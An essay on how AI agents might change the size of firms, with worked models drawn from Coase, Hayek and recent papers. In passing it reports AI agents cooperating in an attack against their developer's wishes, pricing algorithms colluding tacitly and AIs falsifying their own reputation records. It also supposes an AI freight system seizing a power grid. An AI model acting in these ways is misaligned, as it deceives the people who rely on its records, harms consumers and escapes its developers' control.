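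AI agents can also cooperate when their developer doesn't want them to. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had cooperated in an attack on another company. Neither case shows how much it matters that the agents are copies. An experiment could test this by keeping an agent's task, information and rewards fixed and changing only whether its partner is a copy or a different model. Some runs would need to hide the partner's identity, to separate the effect of thinking alike from the effect of favouring copies.

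The tests of merging specialized models measured skills such as mathematics and coding, not whether the copies' goals had also diverged. To test Dai's assumption, developers would have to start with a model that reliably served one principal and train copies of it for very different work. They would then have to check whether each copy would still give up an advantage in its own field when doing so would benefit the principal.

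## Whether AI makes trading or managing cheaper faster

Loyal copies of an AI would make a very large company much easier to run. But AI may also make it easier to buy from other companies, and under Coase's rule the best size for a firm depends on both the cost of managing work internally and the cost of buying it from others.

Suppose a company's first activity costs c a year to manage in-house, the second 2c, the third 3c and so on. Buying any of them from outside costs an extra t in searching, bargaining and checking. The company should keep adding activities until the next one costs as much to manage as to buy, which happens when the number of activities is

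k = t ÷ c

| | Cost of buying (t) | Cost of managing (c) | Activities in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Both ten times cheaper | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Only managing gets cheaper | 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Only trading gets cheaper | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The efficient size of a company depends only on the ratio of the cost of trading to the cost of managing. An economy of 10,000 activities starts with 100 companies of equal size, each running 100 activities. A single company could efficiently run everything only if the ratio rose a hundredfold. Managing would have to become a hundred times cheaper if the cost of trading stayed the same, or a thousand times cheaper if AI also made trading ten times cheaper.

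The result also depends on how fast the cost of managing rises with size. If the k-th activity costs c × k² to manage, the company stops growing at √(t ÷ c) activities, so making management ten times cheaper only makes the company about three times as large. If each activity costs the same to manage however many there are, the company should do everything itself when managing is cheaper than buying, and buy everything otherwise. Loyal copies might bring companies close to this case, where a small change in either cost could greatly change a company's size.

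When both costs are low, a company loses less by being the wrong size. A company that manages 200 activities instead of 100 wastes about 5,000 a year in the first row of the table and about 500 in the second. Competition would then do less to push companies towards their most efficient size, and their size might depend more on the law or on how much their owners wanted control.

### The case for cheaper trade

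*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents could dramatically reduce transaction costs. Many of these costs are wages for work that an AI agent might do very cheaply. The drug company's agent could ask a thousand carriers for quotes, bargain with all of them at once, and start a year before it needed a ship.

Trades that used to be too small to bother with could also become worthwhile. The 186 deals in Anthropic's trial with trading agents averaged about $22, so an hour of human haggling could easily have cost more than the goods. Shahidi and colleagues also cite a study in which job seekers did better when an AI interviewed them than when a human did.

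They don't claim that markets will necessarily work better. If 1,000 job seekers send five applications each, employers have 5,000 to read. If AI makes applying so easy that each job seeker sends 500, employers have half a million to read and no more jobs to offer, so choosing an applicant becomes harder. One solution is to charge for attention. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for websites, has introduced a feature that lets site owners charge AI agents for reading their pages.

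Sellers may also respond to better shoppers by making their prices harder to compare. The internet mostly didn't eliminate price differences, although many economists expected it to because buyers could search so easily. One seller can also pretend to be many. If the drug company receives quotes from fifty carriers, it needs to know that they aren't all the same carrier. A company doesn't have this problem with its own freight division.

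The buyer's agent might not fully serve the buyer's interests either. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers. A borrowed agent may be more convenient and have better access to the platform's data, but it may steer people towards whatever earns the platform the most.

The chapter covers agents that work for people and companies, not superintelligence. It gives good reasons to expect the cost of trading (t) to fall, but this makes companies smaller only if the cost of managing (c) falls by less.

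### Why the answer may differ between industries

Klein and Wieczorek accept that AI could reduce control loss and let each manager supervise more workers, which would favour larger companies. But they expect trading costs to fall further in industries where knowledge goes out of date quickly, such as medicine, law and software. In industries with more stable knowledge, such as logistics and manufacturing, they expect companies to grow. If they are right, the shipping line might buy up its rivals, and the drug company might hand over much of its research to small specialists.

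They think specialists have an advantage in fast-moving fields partly because, like the suppliers in Stigler's theory, they can spread the cost of keeping up across many clients. This is a good reason for an ordinary company to buy legal research, but a weaker argument against a giant company doing its own, since it could spread the cost just as widely across 200 divisions.

Two of their other reasons apply better to a giant company. A specialist can update its AI without testing the change against everything else a large company does. Customers can also quickly replace a specialist that does bad work, while a failing department may survive for years because of office politics. AI workers might reduce the politics, but the company would still have to find a replacement, which is the problem Shah raised.

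Klein and Wieczorek also model the cost of checking a task that involves k suppliers:

checking cost = b·k^γ + d·q·k²

The first term is the cost of checking each supplier's work separately, which grows slowly if the same tests can be used again and γ is therefore below 1. The second is the cost of checking that the pieces fit together, where q is the fraction of suppliers whose work depends on the others'. With b and d both equal to 1 and γ equal to 0.5, the costs are:

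| Suppliers in one task | No work depends on other suppliers' (q = 0) | A tenth of it does (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 4 | 29.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,010 |

They therefore expect research and document work to spread across many suppliers more easily than payment settlement, where every record has to agree with every other. As with other coordination costs, a company that owned all 100 systems would face the same checks. Under the formula, a single owner has an advantage only if a mismatch is easier to fix when nobody has to argue about who caused it.

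Even if small specialists win, power may not be widely spread. Klein and Wieczorek expect a few enormous "orchestrators" to receive requests and pass the work to many specialists, with few medium-sized companies in between. They warn that an orchestrator that controlled identity, reputation or pricing could take the specialists' income. The specialists would still be separate authorities, but refusing the orchestrator's terms could leave them without customers.

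They have not tested their prediction against data on how firm sizes change over time. Their early evidence is that adding a new tool through a shared standard often takes about the same effort regardless of how many tools are already connected. This supports the claim that connecting tools becomes easier, but it doesn't show that companies become smaller.

### The case for larger companies

Hadfield and Koh consider the opposite possibility. The obstacles that keep human firms from growing without limit seem to them "intrinsic" to humans but not to AI. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers may be able to design them not to shirk.

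Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop that could make large companies more efficient. AI workers produce data as they work, and their company can use the data to improve every copy. A shipping line with 1,000 AI dispatchers might find from one dispatcher's data that a port is always slow on Mondays, and update the other 999 by the next day. A company with more dispatchers would learn faster, attract more customers and collect more data. However, an independent company that supplied dispatchers to every shipping line would have even more data, so the loop could also favour companies that specialize.

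AI could also help a company expand into other industries. If what an AI learns in one field helps it in another, an AI that plans freight well might already have most of the skills it needs to manage a power grid. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which companies can combine their capabilities by merging or divide them by splitting up. As AI makes it cheaper to maintain different capabilities in one organization, and as different markets come to value similar capabilities, the economy switches suddenly from many specialized companies to a few large ones that operate in many industries.

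The change could be sudden if companies were all alike. Suppose a hundred companies would each gain 10 from adding a second line of business, but maintaining it would cost each of them 12. If AI lowers that cost to 11, none of them expands, but once it falls to 9, they all want to. Real companies differ, so the change would probably be more gradual.

In the same chapter, Hadfield and Koh expect AI to reduce trading costs too, so the chapter doesn't establish which cost will fall faster. They warn that AI agents may be hard for people to control, partly because nobody can be sure what goals an agent has learned. A company might lose less money to shirking but have to spend the savings on checking its agents' goals.

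### Hayek and the knowledge of people on the spot

Even a company with only loyal workers would have to find out what was happening in each of its markets. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could do this for a whole economy. He was responding mainly to Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who thought a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets.

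Hayek replied that the necessary information is never "given" to a single mind. Much of it concerns particular times and places, such as which lorry is about to leave half empty or which warehouse has spare stock. The people who know these things may find them hard to explain, and the facts may have changed before a report reaches the planner.

Prices let people act on each other's knowledge without sharing all of it. If a storm closes a port, the price of freight rises, and a drug company delays its less urgent shipments even if it never hears about the storm. A planner would have to know about the storm, the available ships and the urgency of every shipment.

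This argument doesn't depend on anyone being selfish, so it would still apply if every worker were loyal. But it is mainly about who should make decisions, and whoever decides doesn't have to be the owner. A company could put a copy of its AI in every port and let each copy decide what to load. It could also use internal prices to coordinate them. Explaining why there would be separate owners requires a further argument.

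### When local knowledge can be copied

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make such an argument in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, then explain how AI could reverse it. They use the property-rights theory of the firm, in which owning something affects how much effort people put into making it useful.

In their model, a headquarters works with two local managers, who might each run a café. All three can put in effort that a contract can't fully specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. They later divide the income using the Shapley value, a formula that bases each party's share on what it adds to the groups it could join.

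Suppose first that only the manager can know her neighbourhood's tastes. Headquarters would have little use for the café without her, so owning it wouldn't change headquarters' incentives. If she owns it, she can keep running it even if negotiations with headquarters fail, which gives her more reason to learn what her customers want. The café is therefore worth more if she owns it, which is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's version of Hayek's conclusion.

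Now suppose that AI can record what the manager knows and send it to headquarters. The model then depends on two numbers:

- λ is how much more valuable the manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. If λ is 2, the effort is worth twice as much.
- α is the fraction of her effort's value that she could get by running her own café without headquarters.

A manager who owns her café gets one sixth of what her effort adds when she works only with headquarters, plus half of what it adds when she works alone. If headquarters owns both cafés, she loses the second part but the first is multiplied by λ. She also gets a third of what her effort adds when all three work together, which is the same in both cases. Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to make an effort when

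λ ÷ 6 > 1 ÷ 6 + α ÷ 2

which is the same as

λ > 1 + 3α

If she could get a fifth of the value by herself, central ownership is better when joint direction makes her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. If she could get half, the threshold rises to 2.5 times. Central ownership can also be better below these thresholds if headquarters' effort matters enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons to think that knowledge is becoming easier to move. Companies can digitize old records, and AI can learn skills from recordings of people at work and find patterns that no human would notice. A shopkeeper may once have known much more about local customers than a distant executive did, but Walmart can now analyze detailed sales data from its shops in one place. A central AI could process far more of this information than a human manager.

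Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They also warn that concentrating economic power could concentrate political power.

In the model, the two managers can't work together unless headquarters is involved, so it compares only two ways of organizing a business that already has a centre. This is an important limitation for AI systems that might trade with each other, because the drug and freight systems might need no centre if they could deal with each other directly.

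The case for local ownership also disappears if an AI manager, like the one that ran the supplier in the founder's place, works equally hard no matter who gets the income. Any benefit from joint direction would then be a reason to have a single owner.

### Knowledge can also move away from headquarters

Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that headquarters holds much of the knowledge that is hard to explain. The head office of a café chain may know how to run an advertising campaign or manage suppliers, while its cafés mostly follow a manual. If AI could give an independent café the head office's skills, the owner might have less reason to join the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's mechanism would then work in the opposite direction.

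Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals using AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it. He also points to online marketplaces, where millions of small sellers share payment and logistics tools but run their own businesses. For AI to help small businesses stay independent, many people need access to good AI. By late 2024, 40 per cent of American adults aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI, which suggests that access can spread quickly. But a small company can use a model without controlling it, so it might still depend on one large AI supplier.

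Both papers say AI can make knowledge easier to move, but they differ on where the most useful knowledge is now. That probably varies by industry. A central AI at the drug company might benefit from the records of every hospital that uses the company's medicines, while a small laboratory might benefit just as much from the company's experience with regulators.

### What current theories of the firm leave out

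Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs argue in *Transformative AI and Firms* that economists would have to revise several theories of the firm if AI could outthink humans in most fields. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when they published it, though OpenAI didn't support the work.

One of their examples shows why companies have been useful for moving knowledge between people. In 1985, engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita were trying to build a home bread-making machine, but the dough kept baking unevenly, and X-rays didn't show why. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, then spent months as an apprentice to a hotel baker and learned how he stretched and twisted the dough. She and the engineers needed another year to build that motion into the machine.

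An AI baker could pass its skill to another AI in the time it takes to copy its weights, even if neither could explain the skill. If companies exist partly to help people learn such skills from each other, AIs may have less need for companies. But a company might not want to give its weights to an outsider, so copying could still be much easier within a company than between companies.

Chatterji and colleagues consider what would happen if secrets became impossible to keep. A drug company may now make a coating itself for fear that a supplier would steal the recipe. If the supplier's AI could work out the recipe from a finished pill, making the coating in-house would no longer keep it secret. The company might as well buy from the supplier, so AI would have lowered the cost of trading.

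They also suggest that opportunism, such as hold-up, might matter less when machines do most of the trading. That seems optimistic, since AIs that serve rival owners can still hold each other up. Their argument is more persuasive when applied to the theory that companies exist partly to monitor team members who might shirk, because AI workers might need much less monitoring.

Chatterji and colleagues note that an even more capable AI, able to plan a whole economy, might solve Hayek's problem without markets and make companies obsolete. But they add that dividing scarce resources among many agents with different wants is a very hard calculation, even for an advanced AI. Such an AI might keep markets because they would require less computation than planning.

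### Why open trade can make countries smaller

Countries face a similar tradeoff, which Alesina and Spolaore (1997) modelled in *On the Number and Size of Nations*. A larger population can share the cost of a government, but because people want different things, more of them will live under policies they dislike. Alesina and Spolaore concluded that a more open world economy would have more countries, because a small country that can trade freely doesn't need a large market at home.

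In a simplified version, each person in a country of s million people pays 100 ÷ s for government, and disagreement costs each person s. If borders are closed, the small home market costs each person another 300 ÷ s, and the total is lowest when the country has 20 million people. Free trade removes that last cost, so the best size falls to 10 million. A region of 200 million people would then have twenty countries instead of ten.

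AI systems that can rely on trade would similarly have less need to own what they use. The freight system could buy electricity instead of taking over the grid. But if it judged that the grid system might cut it off, owning a power station would be more attractive.

Shared goals would make larger groups easier to govern, even though open trade would make them less necessary. If the AIs in this example agreed so closely that each lost s ÷ 100 from disagreement instead of s, the best size under free trade would rise from 10 million to 100 million. In practice, a country's size also depends on its wars, its geography and what its people think of their neighbours, so the best size in the model may never occur.

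### What the evidence shows so far

Some evidence about trading comes from Magentic Marketplace (2025), a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study AI agents acting as customers or businesses. The best models came close to ideal results when search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. All of them strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

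If real agents behaved like this, businesses would compete to reply quickly instead of improving their products. The low cost of bargaining would then hide large losses from bad purchases. But the experiment used 2025 models, and developers might be able to fix the bias by having agents wait for several offers. The experiment also didn't compare the market with a single company doing the same work.

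Pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory results and evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Separate ownership therefore doesn't guarantee the benefits of competition, because customers of colluding sellers may end up paying prices like those of a monopoly.

Evidence about firm size is mixed. *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (Brynjolfsson, Malone, Gurbaxani and Kambil, 1994) found that the average firm became smaller after investment in information technology, which fits the idea that computers made it easier to buy from outsiders. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson, 2024) found that companies that invested more in AI grew faster in sales and employment, with the growth concentrated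 among companies that were already large.

Neither result settles what AI agents will do. The first is about much older technology, and the second covers years before language models could bargain or manage projects. The growth in the second study also came mainly from new products, so it doesn't show that managing became cheaper relative to buying. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the early evidence is largely consistent with their prediction of larger firms.

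The number of employees will also become a worse measure of size as AI does more of the work. Klein and Wieczorek use WhatsApp as an example of how much a small team can do. It had about 55 employees and more than 450 million users when Facebook bought it for $19 billion in 2014. A future company with ten employees and a million AI agents could control more than any company does today. To learn whether AI leads to unification, researchers would need to measure how much work and property come under one authority, and how much each company buys from others.

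### From companies with owners to AIs that own themselves

Most of this work is about AI agents that people or companies own, in an economy with courts. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a typical example, suggests that AI agents doing research for different organizations would need some way to pay each other for resources. An AI that acted for itself would change the costs of both trading and managing.

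Some trading costs would fall if AI systems traded for themselves, because they wouldn't have to guess what a person wants. An agent that shops for someone does have to guess, and small mistakes can matter a great deal. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf. In the model, when people care about enough different qualities, someone does better by meeting just two people in person than by letting an imperfect clone search an unlimited number of other clones.

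Other trading costs could rise, because a court might have nobody to hold responsible. Hadfield and Koh suggest that the law could require every AI agent to have a registered human or company responsible for its actions. Alternatively, the law could treat AIs somewhat like corporations and let them sue and be sued. Each AI would then need its own property that a court could seize. Without either system, other parties would have good reason to demand payment in advance or refuse to deal with an AI.

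A record of past behaviour could help, because an AI that cheated once would find it harder to trade again. But the AI might be able to delete or falsify the record. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Pei in which cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players who can manipulate their records this way, but can sometimes survive among players with medium-length lives. AIs might last a very long time, so they could need records that none of them can alter.

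Managing could also become harder. An AI with its own property and aims would care who controlled that property after a merger, much as the founder of a human company does. The strongest arguments for very large AI companies depend on the AIs being loyal workers, so they apply less well to AIs independent enough to decide whether to merge.
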